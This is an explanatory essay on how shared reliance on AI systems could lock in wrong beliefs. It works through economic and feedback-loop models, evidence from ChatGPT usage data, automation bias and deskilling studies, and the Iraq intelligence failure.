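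In July 2026 the Bank used similar words to warn of a different danger, that "correlated momentum-driven positions" could worsen a fall in share prices, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). It was concerned about investors' bets on AI companies, whether or not the investors used AI to choose them. The Bank later said that the unwinding of stretched positions had amplified July's fall in AI shares, but that the trouble had not spread to core markets, as The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* reported.

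The July fall is evidence that crowded positions can amplify losses, but not that a shared model caused the crowding. Investors could already reach the same view by reading the same news. AI agents could make the problem worse by acting on that view faster. If fund managers had to approve each sale, the sales would probably be more spread out, even if every manager approved. But Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, said in June that relying on a person to check everything an agent does was unlikely to be realistic, according to Cyprus Mail.

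## What lock-in means and how shared trust can produce it

If a hundred councils act on the same wrong forecast, the damage depends partly on how soon they notice and change course. Monoculture can explain why they were all wrong at once. They could still all correct the mistake the following month, so the worry depends on a fourth premise, that they would not.

A viewpoint is locked in if it passes three tests:

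1. It is dominant, so most decisions in some field rest on it.
2. It would persist even after the evidence, or people's considered aims, had turned against it.
3. Giving it up costs more the longer people rely on it.

The cost in the third test can be money or the amount of contrary evidence people would need to change their minds. This test separates lock-in from slowness. A ministry that always takes a year to replace a flood map is slow. A ministry is becoming locked in if replacing the map would take one year now but five years a decade from now, because officials keep basing budgets and other maps on it.

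### How lock-in differs from similar problems

Algorithmic monoculture meets the first test but does not necessarily meet the others. For example, a hundred councils could all use the same flood model on yearly contracts and switch when a better one appeared.

A justified consensus can last a long time without being locked in. Doctors have agreed for decades that smoking causes lung cancer, and they still do because the evidence supports it. If large, careful studies began to show otherwise, most doctors would eventually change their minds.

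Vendor lock-in can occur without lock-in to a viewpoint. A council that cannot afford new software may still know that its supplier's map leaves out groundwater, and correct for this by hand. Conversely, a ministry might change supplier in an afternoon and keep the same viewpoint, because models from different companies tend to raise similar topics.

Some writers use "lock-in" to mean something much larger, the permanent entrenchment of a society's values by a ruler or an advanced AI system. The three tests are less strict. A flood formula that a ministry can't get rid of for 15 years would pass them, even though it isn't permanent.

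### A correct belief that nobody could revise

Suppose the shared flood model correctly predicts that the Terraces flood in heavy rain, every authority accepts this, and no one looks into it further. Whether the belief is locked in depends on the definition used.

An account of path dependence on the legal website FindLaw uses "lock-in" only for bad outcomes, where something better exists, people know about it, and switching would not cost much. By this definition, a correct belief cannot be locked in, and neither can an old system that would cost more to replace than the replacement would be worth.

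The second test gives a different result because it depends on how the authorities would respond if the evidence changed. If they would investigate gauge readings that contradicted the model, their belief is justified. If they would dismiss the readings as faulty because they contradicted the model, the belief is locked in, even though it is true. It does no harm yet, but it would if, for example, a developer laid new drains that kept the Terraces dry and the ministry kept paying for ponds there.

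FindLaw's definition is easier to apply, since an observer can compare two existing products without guessing how people would behave in hypothetical circumstances. But it can identify lock-in only after something better has appeared. The test of persistence can give an earlier warning, though accuracy checks won't help, because a correct belief passes them even if it is locked in. A ministry could instead add invented readings to a trial exercise and see whether its analysts open a review. It could also check whether outside objections have changed its methods before, as they did with Defra's risk bands.

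### How early choices can settle an outcome

The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the best-known model of lock-in. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers use both sides at first, but if one side gets far enough ahead by chance, it becomes the safer choice and soon everyone drives there. A small event, such as a dog running into the road on the first morning, might determine which side they end up using.

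His formal model has two technologies and two kinds of user with different tastes. Each technology improves as more people adopt it, and the users choose one at a time in an unpredictable order. Suppose councils are choosing between two flood models, A and B. Coastal councils value A at 3.5 points more than B, and inland councils prefer B by the same margin. Each council that adopts a model makes it worth one point more to later buyers, because the council's staff report errors and supply data. The next council to choose is equally likely to be coastal or inland.

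At first, coastal councils buy A and inland councils buy B. But once A is four councils ahead, it is worth half a point more than B even to an inland council, so every later council buys A. Likewise, if B gets four ahead first, every later council buys B. Until then, each purchase is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one, and one model gets four ahead after 16 purchases on average.

At the start, each model has an even chance of winning. If the first three councils to buy happen to be coastal, A's chance rises to seven in eight. The expiry dates of a few old contracts could therefore decide which model the whole country uses. Arthur calls these "small events", meaning circumstances too minor for an observer to include in a model of the market.

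The example also passes the third test. When A is four ahead, a subsidy worth just over half a point would persuade an inland council to buy B. After ten more councils have bought A, the subsidy would have to exceed 10.5 points. Arthur warns that governments can find it hard to keep two such technologies in use. A small subsidy doesn't help the technology that has fallen behind, and a large one can drive out the leader.

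Everyone in the model chooses sensibly, but the result can still be poor. B might have improved twice as fast as A if it had found enough early users, but no single council gains by adopting it early. In the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur adds that expectations can make this worse, because a council that expects others to buy A has a further reason to buy it too.

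Lock-in happens only if the benefits of adopting a technology keep growing as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first, so it tends to share the market with other sources. Two technologies can also coexist if their improvement levels off. A flood model might improve a lot with its first 20 councils and very little with the next 80. The benefits of compatibility are less likely to level off. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of a railway gauge, which is worth more to a railway when more connecting lines use it. Similarly, two councils can add up their flood losses only if they counted them in the same categories.

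Arthur's 1989 paper has more than 13,000 citations, according to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, but critics doubt that this kind of lock-in is common. One of Arthur's examples is the QWERTY keyboard, which an inventor arranged in 1873 to stop the typing bars from jamming. Typists kept the layout after the problem had gone, and Arthur mentioned a report that a rival layout was 35% faster. *What is lock-in*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes researchers who looked for such cases in markets and in the laboratory. They found so few that they placed the danger "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace".

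Arthur's model also leaves out false beliefs, because its users know exactly what each technology is worth to them when they choose. It can explain why councils might keep a flood map they know is second-rate, but not how they could become certain of something untrue.

### How a belief can return as fresh evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) offers an explanation of lock-in that doesn't depend on switching costs. In its model, people report their beliefs to an AI system, which combines the reports and sends back the result. The people then revise their beliefs and report again. Each side treats what the other sends as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what that side sent earlier.

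Suppose 20 officials are estimating how high a river will rise in a severe flood. In each round, every official takes one new reading, which has some random error. Each official has a private estimate, which is the average of her own readings, and an overall belief, which also takes account of what the AI told her. She reports only the overall belief.

Trust determines how much each side discounts the other's confidence. A trust of 1 means accepting it in full, and a trust of 0.2 means counting it at a fifth. Suppose each of 20 officials is as confident as 100 independent readings would justify, and the AI's trust in each of them is 0.2. The AI counts each report as 20 readings, and the 20 reports together as 400. If the officials' trust in the AI is 0.3, each of them counts its answer as 120 readings, which is more than the original 100 although nobody has taken a new reading of the river.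 If their trust in the AI is 0.2, each counts its answer as 80.

The general condition for lock-in is

number of people × the AI's trust in them × their trust in the AI > 1

For the officials, trust values of 0.2 and 0.3 give 20 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.2, which is above the threshold. Values of 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.8, which is below it. Above the threshold, each echo of the officials' evidence is stronger than the last. Below it, they still count their evidence more than once, but each echo is weaker and they recover from early errors.

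The following figures come from applying Qiu and colleagues' equations to the 20 officials, assuming the AI takes no readings of its own. Confidence is measured as the number of independent readings that would justify it.

| Round | Readings taken by all 20 officials | Each official's confidence, product 0.8 | Each official's confidence, product 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 23 | 39 |
| 20 | 400 | 64 | 212 |
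| 40 | 800 | 160 | 2,040 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 460 | about 545,000 |

In both cases, the group receives 20 new readings a round. With a product of 0.8, confidence eventually grows at a steady rate too, but it stays below what the readings justify because everyone discounts everyone else. With a product of 1.2, confidence grows exponentially, eventually by about 20% every two rounds. By round 28 it exceeds what the readings justify, and from then on new evidence matters less and less.

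Suppose that engineers dredge the river after round 40, and every later reading reflects the new, lower level. With a product of 0.8, the officials' belief eventually moves all the way to the new level. This is slow because the model has them average their old readings with their new ones, and by round 400 their belief is about 90% of the way there. With a product of 1.2, their belief moves only 2.6% of the way, however long they keep measuring. It would have moved 16% if the dredging had come after round 20. The officials with the higher product therefore pass the second and third tests, since they resist contrary evidence and resist it more strongly the longer the loop has run.

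### How wrong the locked-in belief would be

Qiu and colleagues prove that, above the threshold, the probability that the belief settles on the truth is zero. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the river's level can take any value and the proof counts an estimate that is a millimetre out as false. Suppose a single reading is typically wrong by 50 cm, and the officials' errors are independent. With a product of 1.2, the belief they lock in will typically be wrong by about 2.4 cm, which is about as accurate as a plain average of their first 22 rounds of readings and good enough for most flood walls. The belief becomes dangerous only if the river's level changes, for example after dredging, because the officials can't revise it.

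Two changes would make the initial error larger. If the trusts were 0.5 and 0.6, the product would be 6, the belief would rest mostly on the first two or three rounds, and the typical error would be 7 or 8 cm. If the early gauges all shared a fault, the officials would lock in the resulting error, because averaging can't remove it.

Qiu and colleagues' theorem makes sense only for officials' overall beliefs, which are also what their proof covers. They mistakenly print it with the symbol for private estimates. An official's private estimate is the average of her own readings, so it approaches the truth regardless of the AI's output.

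The theorem also requires trust to last. Qiu and colleagues extend it to trust that varies, but only if trust changes slowly and the product stays above 1 by some margin. Suppose that after round 40 the officials notice the gap between the AI's answer and their own gauges and halve their trust in the AI. The product falls to 0.6. Their excess confidence then shrinks by 40% every two rounds, and more than 99% of it is gone after 20 rounds. If they waited until round 100 to halve their trust, they would need about 42 rounds to bring their excess confidence down to the same level. Lock-in in this model is therefore reversible for anyone who becomes suspicious, but the officials never do, because nothing in the model makes them compare the AI's record with their own.

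If trust stays the same, a large number of users makes the threshold easy to cross. With 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each member of a large group less weight, and may care less about a poll of five million than about a talk with five friends. An AI system might also give each user less weight as the number of users grows. If its developers fixed the total weight it gave to users' opinions, adding more users would not raise the product.

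Dividing the users among separate systems lowers the product. If the 20 officials split into four groups of five, each with its own AI and the original trust levels of 0.2 and 0.3, the product for each group is 0.3 (5 × 0.2 × 0.3). This works only if the four systems don't learn from one another's users.

Personalised assistants are the extreme case of this division, with only one user per assistant. Qiu and colleagues argue that they merely replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, because lock-in can happen with any number of people. In their model, however, lock-in is much harder with a single user. The user's trust in the assistant multiplied by the assistant's trust in the user must exceed 1 on its own, so at least one of them has to give the other's report more weight than its stated confidence.

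The model leaves out much that could correct an error. Qiu and colleagues mention human fact-checking and abilities that AI systems acquire without learning from people, but they consider it an open question how these affect the loop. For example, a flood model that uses live data from river gauges has evidence that doesn't depend on any official's opinion.

### A model in which the AI's speed matters

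*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar loop with different assumptions. Each person receives one piece of evidence at the start and none afterwards. People then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people they listen to, and with the output of an AI system trained on everyone's beliefs. They always reach a consensus, with or without the AI. The paper evaluates this consensus by how far it lies from the plain average of all the original evidence.

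The consensus can be wrong because some people have more influence than others. Suppose 15 of the 20 officials work at head office and five in the region, and everyone gives colleagues in their own office four times as much weight as colleagues in the other. The five regional officials hold a quarter of the evidence, so they should have 25% of the influence on the consensus. Without an AI they have about 15%, because officials at head office mostly listen to each other.

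Suppose there is also an AI that counts all 20 officials equally and makes up 30% of what each of them listens to. The region's influence rises to about 19% if the AI replaces 90% of its output with the officials' current beliefs in each round, and to about 24% if it replaces only 5%. Slower updating helps the region more because the AI's output retains more of what the officials thought before head office persuaded them.

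Slow updating helps only if the AI gives people suitable weights. If it gave the five regional officials a tenth of the total weight instead of a quarter, their influence would fall to about 13% with the fast AI and 11% with the slow one. Developers don't usually know who listens to whom, so they would need one set of weights that improves the consensus across a whole range of plausible networks. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such weights exist if the AI updates slowly enough, but that there are essentially none if it updates too fast.

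They also compare one global AI with several local ones, each trained on people who know about a particular topic. The local systems improved learning in every environment they considered, and replacing them with a global system made learning worse on at least one topic. For flood policy, this favours a system trained on people who know the local drains over one that blends opinions from the whole country.

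This model can't show whether a consensus would survive contrary evidence, because no new evidence arrives in it. It supports Qiu and colleagues' concern about AI that learns from beliefs it has already influenced, but the consensus it describes is distorted, not locked in.

### A simulation with 100 agents

Qiu and colleagues ran a simulation to test whether language models would behave as their equations predict. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The topics were four opinions from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, including that population decline would be good for future generations and that Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

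In each round, the agents consulted the authority, which had access to the group's beliefs, and then restated their views in fewer than ten words. One agent began with the belief that "RBG's pride cost her legacy by not retiring earlier". After consulting the authority, it wrote that her resilience had justified her decision to stay.

A larger model scored each belief from 0 to 1. On the Ginsburg question, the agents started in two camps, with an overall average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. The group ended near 0.9 or 0.1 on every topic, and Qiu and colleagues report that this held across eight runs.

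The instructions may have contributed to these extremes. They told the agents that the authority had expertise in the topic, although it drew its views from the group. They also required an unambiguous stance and forbade the answer that the issue was complex, whereas people who consult a chatbot can remain undecided. One model also played every part, so the agents were probably more alike than 100 people would be.

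The simulation is stronger evidence that a view can dominate a group than that it will persist. The authority received no outside evidence, so the agents never had to choose between its view and new facts. Most of the topics were also matters of judgement with no correct answer. Qiu and colleagues say they want to study how groups respond when both an AI authority and new empirical evidence are present.

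### Evidence from ChatGPT users

For their other test, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a data set of 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT, collected over a year through a website that gave access to OpenAI's models. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use.

The researchers measured how varied the users' messages were. Software extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader groups towards the trunk. They then took pairs of concepts from the messages and found the smallest branch that contained both. If most pairs share only a branch near the trunk, the messages cover a wide range of ideas. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

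If the loop exists, variety should fall over time. On these value-laden concepts, it fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. Across all concepts, it fell for both groups. Other measures of variety also gave conflicting results for GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues considered whether people had moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but doubted that this could explain the difference on value-laden concepts.

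They also checked whether the trend bent on the days when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences, such as a gradual change in who used the site, should not alter the trend abruptly on those dates. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three switches they could test. Two of these were switches to newer versions of GPT-3.5. The downward turn was fairly consistent across measures for the June 2023 version, but for the January 2024 version several other measures showed no clear change and one turned upwards.

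A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for their language, their habits and the date. All six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant. The main one narrowly missed the usual standard, with a p-value of 0.07. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.)

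Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why variety fell at these dates. A new version may be better at some tasks, which would change what people ask it to do without changing their beliefs. The link to training is also indirect, because OpenAI may never have trained on these conversations. The researchers assume that WildChat's users resembled ChatGPT's users in general.

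Even if variety did fall, that alone would not be lock-in. The measure records which concepts people mention, so it treats a user who argues for the death penalty the same as one who argues against it, and a group could become less varied on this measure while its disagreements grew. It also doesn't measure whether anyone would resist contrary evidence. The newest models in the data date from January 2024, so the data doesn't cover how people respond to the far more capable systems that came later.

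A randomised experiment would be more informative. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies are best placed to run one, since they have the users and control the models. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some volunteers but not others, then track how both groups' beliefs change.

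## Why a shared error may go unnoticed

The 20 officials measuring the river could have escaped lock-in by noticing that their gauges disagreed with the AI, because they had gauges in the right places and knew how to read them. An institution that relies on one AI system may lose both advantages. The system can direct inspectors away from the places where its errors would show, and officials who leave the analysis to it may forget, or never learn, how to recognise a wrong answer.

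### Two districts with the same fraud rate

Suppose a ministry pays grants for flood repairs and inspects some of the claims. 10% of claims are fraudulent in each of two districts, North and South. By chance, the ministry's records start with 12 fraud cases in North and 10 in South. Each month, a model assigns all 100 inspections to the district with more recorded cases.

Over a year, inspectors check 1,200 claims in North and find about 120 frauds, bringing the recorded totals to 132 in North and 10 in South. They check no claims in South, so the records would be the same even if 30% of claims there were fraudulent. The data still appear to confirm the model, because every new case was found in the area it had flagged.

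Now suppose the ministry sets aside 20 of the 100 inspections, divides them equally between the districts and picks the claims at random. The table shows the expected results after a year.

| Inspections | South's true fraud rate | Recorded cases, North and South | Frauds per 100 inspections, North and South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses all | 10% | 132 and 10 | 10 and unknown |
| Model chooses all | 30% | 132 and 10 | 10 and unknown |
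| 20 a month at random | 10% | 120 and 22 | 10 and 10 |
| 20 a month at random | 30% | 120 and 46 | 10 and 30 |

In the last row, South has three times as much fraud, but the model still sends its 80 inspections to North because North has more recorded cases. The random inspections expose the error only if someone compares the frauds found per inspection. A year of random inspections would easily distinguish a fraud rate of 10% from 30%, but not from 12%. If South's true rate were 5%, they would also lead the ministry to catch about six fewer frauds a year than if it had sent every inspector to North.

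Police forces that use software to direct patrols face a similar problem. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a gentler rule, under which an officer's chance of visiting an area equals that area's share of recorded crime. If two areas have the same crime rate, the chance that the next recorded crime comes from the first is

first area's records ÷ total records

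With 12 records for the first area and 10 for the second, the chance that a patrol visits the first is 12/22, or about 55%. Each discovery then raises the chance of another visit to the same area. The shares eventually settle at levels that depend on early luck. In this example, the first area's share would typically settle between 44% and 65%, and further patrols would never reveal that the correct share was 50%.

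If one area has a crime rate of 10% and the other 11%, the rule eventually sends every patrol to the second. With rates this close, it would typically take billions of recorded crimes before nine patrols in ten went to one area. The loop runs faster when the rates differ more or old records drop out. In a simulation based on two districts of Oakland, California, with old records gradually removed, the model eventually sent all patrols to one district, although estimates of drug use there would have justified only 56.7% of them.

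Residents' reports can greatly weaken the feedback loop, because people report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports don't remove the error completely. But if reports and police discoveries count equally, and residents of both districts report crime equally reliably, their formula puts the Oakland district's share at about 60%, only three points too high. They also show how to correct the records by giving less weight to discoveries in heavily patrolled areas. This correction works only if officers visit both areas, so it could not have helped a ministry that never inspected South.

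### Outcomes that nobody sees

An institution learns the outcome only for the cases it selected, then uses those outcomes to train or judge the system that selects. Researchers call this problem selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court never learns whether a defendant it kept in jail would have returned for trial. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the same problem in child protection, where some outcomes are visible only for families that an agency chose to investigate. As D’Amour pointed out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

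Missing data can teach a model the opposite of the truth. Suppose doctors have 1,000 patients with normal heart traces and 1,000 with abnormal ones. Of the patients with normal traces, 50 have a disease that the trace doesn't show. The doctors test 40 of those 50 and 60 of the other 950 because they have worrying symptoms. Of the patients with abnormal traces, a quarter have a disease, and the doctors test 90% of all 1,000, whether or not they have other symptoms.

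| Share with disease | Normal trace | Abnormal trace |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 5% | 25% |
| Tested patients | 40% | 25% |
| Untested patients | 1% | 25% |

A model trained only on the traces of tested patients will predict higher risk for patients with normal traces than for those with abnormal ones. This pattern does hold among the tested patients, so checking the model against their results will reveal no error.

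Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found signs of this in hospital data. They trained three models to predict which emergency patients would need a stent or bypass, using the heart traces of patients who had gone on to have an invasive test. Each model's score was the chance that it ranked a patient with the outcome above a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients but 0.38 to 0.48 among untested patients, whom they tended to rank in the wrong order.

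The researchers could not know which untested patients had needed a stent, so they used deaths and other serious heart events within 30 days as a substitute. That change of measure could explain some of the drop, but it can't explain all of it. Models trained on forms of heart disease that do appear on the trace still scored 0.68 to 0.71 for the same events in untested patients, while one trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't appear, scored 0.31.

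### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In the fraud example, the model changes what people record but not how much fraud occurs. A forecast can also change the outcome itself, as when a council builds a wall because of a flood warning and the street stays dry. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) named this problem and described performative stability, a state in which a model's predictions fit the outcomes that follow when people act on them, so retraining the model on the new data would not change it.

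A good fit of this kind can hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. The hospital uses a model to select the patients likely to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

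Suppose that with treatment, 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast ones survive for six months, but without it only 20% of those with fast tumours do. If the two groups are equally large and patients with fast tumours stop receiving treatment, the model's score, on the same scale as the heart models, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model would seem to the hospital to have become better at telling the groups apart, but its score would have risen only because more patients with fast tumours were dying.

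Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model's stated probabilities match the outcomes both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model changed no outcomes and was useless for choosing treatments. A flood forecast that prompted good defences would therefore look less accurate afterwards. Their proofs cover a simple case in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, but they show that accuracy after adoption is a poor test of whether a forecast did any good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) argues that a model can shape outcomes and still produce predictions that no practical test could tell apart from the real outcomes.

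The more people use the same forecast, the more likely its errors are to go unnoticed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning, where a model picks up existing patterns, from steering, where its predictions change people's behaviour. If one bank wrongly refuses loans to a district's shops, the shops can borrow elsewhere, and their survival will show that the bank was wrong. But if every bank uses the same forecast, some shops will close for lack of credit, and the closures will look like evidence that the banks were right.

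### Options that nobody tries

People can also miss an error because they have stopped trying the alternative. Hedden and Raghavan think this may be the most compelling objection to monoculture. In their model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two options, always taking the one with the better record so far. Everyone sees the same record under monoculture, while under polyculture people belong to separate groups, each with its own record.

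Suppose ponds protect streets better than walls, but there is a 20% chance that the first few ponds do badly enough to put people off. If everyone relies on one shared record, there is a 20% chance that everyone stops building ponds and never discovers the mistake. With five separate groups whose early luck is independent, the chance that all five give up is about 1 in 3,000. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, monoculture is more likely to leave society unable to tell which option is better. Separate groups help only if someone eventually compares their results, because a group that has given up on ponds can't learn from its own records that it was wrong.

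They reply that real systems explore more than this. Google and Netflix deliberately show some results that they expect to be worse, to test those estimates. A few users who ignore the recommendations or have unusual tastes can also produce enough evidence for everyone else. In hiring, firms can't all hire the same favourite, so they have to try other people. Even so, when Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms that hired repeatedly from 100 candidates, polyculture still hired better people and identified the best ones more reliably than a single ordinary algorithm. A shared algorithm that started with all the firms' information hired better people than polyculture did, and identified the best candidates about as well.

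The reply is more convincing for online platforms, where a bad guess wastes a few minutes of a viewer's time, than for flood defences, which are slow and expensive to test. Hedden and Raghavan accept that where everyone can choose the same option, as councils can, their theorem gives a strong reason to favour polyculture.

### Experts who stop checking

Even when the evidence exists, someone has to notice that it contradicts the AI. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, makes this less likely. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but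 the most experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

Training in the use of AI does not seem to solve this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's answers. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and was free to use or ignore advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. The trial was small, and a written case offers fewer clues than a patient does.

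These doctors had the knowledge to catch the errors. Over time, people who rely on AI may lose that knowledge. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% in the three months after.

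That is about a fifth fewer, a large change for three months. The study was not randomised, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain some of the decline. The doctors may also have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Either way, a hospital that measured only examinations with AI would have missed the decline.

New staff may never acquire the skill. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than classmates without one, but scored 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm, so the harm depended on how pupils used AI.

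*Cognitive Debt* (2026) uses its title term for work that people produce with AI but could not reproduce, verify or correct themselves. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that firms may displace the junior staff who would have become experts, then use AI to check AI because too few people can. Since models from different companies often make the same mistakes, the checking model could easily miss an error that an experienced engineer would have caught.

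### How a whole society could lose knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how individual losses could add up. In their model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how drains work, and knowledge of the particular case, such as the state of the drains under the Terraces. An engineer who studies her own drains learns about them and adds a little to what all engineers know. She has no reason to consider that contribution, because she receives only a tiny share of its benefit. If an AI system tells her about her own drains, she makes a better decision with less effort but adds less to what all engineers know.

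General knowledge also goes out of date. The model measures it as a precision, X, which is higher when people's typical error is smaller. If people's efforts add A to the stock each year and changes in the world add uncertainty D, then

next year's X = 1 ÷ (1/(X + A) + D)

Suppose X is 5 and D is 0.1. Efforts that add 5 a year keep the stock at 5. If AI leads people to halve their contribution to 2.5, the stock falls towards 3.9. It falls further in the full model, because people who understand less about drains in general gain less from studying their own and so cut their effort again.

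Whether the decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people reduce their effort when its reward falls by 1%. When the stock of general knowledge is already small, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter of its earlier level. If the elasticity is 3, people's effort falls only to about 35% of its earlier level, so the stock recovers. If it is 5, effort falls to about 18% and the decline continues. The threshold is an elasticity of 4. Above that, a sufficiently accurate AI eventually reduces general knowledge to zero from any starting point, and a less accurate one does so if the stock starts too low. The AI's advice about particular cases then becomes useless, because under the model's assumptions such advice helps only in combination with general knowledge.

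An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means that a 10% cut in the reward would reduce effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure the elasticity, but they suggest that it is lower where institutions impose a minimum of learning, as medical schools do. Drawing on the paper, the MIT Stone Center proposes a temporary moratorium on AI that gives personal recommendations, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. This remedy would be very harmful if collapse were not a real danger. At any elasticity below 4, more accurate AI permanently lowers the stock of general knowledge but does not destroy it. The model still predicts that modest accuracy can leave people better off on balance.

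*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) challenges the assumption in Acemoglu and colleagues' model that AI cannot produce general knowledge, and points to a long history of similar alarms about new technology. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider a version in which AI generates its own data. Some general knowledge then survives a collapse, but a collapse can still happen if the data are an imperfect substitute for human effort. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, notes that each generation in the model acts once and then disappears, so older people never work alongside younger ones. Robbins argues that including this overlap would change the model's conclusions about when collapse is stable.

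Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing less activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and on Wikipedia pages whose subjects ChatGPT covers well. That fits their account, but activity on Stack Overflow could fall with little loss of knowledge if programmers now ask a chatbot the questions that others had already answered many times.

### How American intelligence misjudged Iraq

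Institutions can share an error for years without AI. In October 2002, a US National Intelligence Estimate, which combines the views of the country's intelligence agencies, concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had no stockpiles of these weapons and had not restarted the nuclear programme.

The Senate Intelligence Committee examined the failure in 2004, and a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb did so in 2005. The committee found that analysts had started from a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. The presumption was reasonable at first, since Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and hidden parts of its programmes from United Nations inspectors in the 1990s. But after the inspectors left in 1998, the United States had little direct evidence, and analysts often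 interpreted this lack as a sign that Iraq was hiding something. They also built new judgements on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward, a practice the committee called "layering".

The commission described a problem much like the one in the fraud example. Analysts took increased activity at suspected chemical weapons sites as a sign of growing production, but American satellites had started photographing those sites more often, which could by itself explain the apparent increase. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested largely on one defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. His account reached analysts in about a hundred separate reports, which could look like a large amount of evidence. The officials who trusted their AI too much made the same mistake when they counted a repeat of an earlier reading as a new one.

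The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and specialists at the Energy Department thought that aluminium tubes, a main piece of evidence, were probably for rockets. The estimate recorded these dissents, but its main conclusions followed the majority. Both inquiries found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, although the committee left the government's use of the intelligence for a later report.

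Inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles, but the agencies did not withdraw their conclusions before the invasion in March 2003. Analysts had spent years reinterpreting reports and photographs, yet the error became undeniable only after the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, searched the country. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991.

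### When AI finds the mistake

AI can also expose errors that human offices have missed. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, used machine learning to examine how emergency doctors decided whom to test for a heart attack. It found that doctors tested many patients who were very unlikely to have had one and failed to test others at high risk. The doctors could not easily have discovered the second mistake themselves, because untested patients had no results to learn from.

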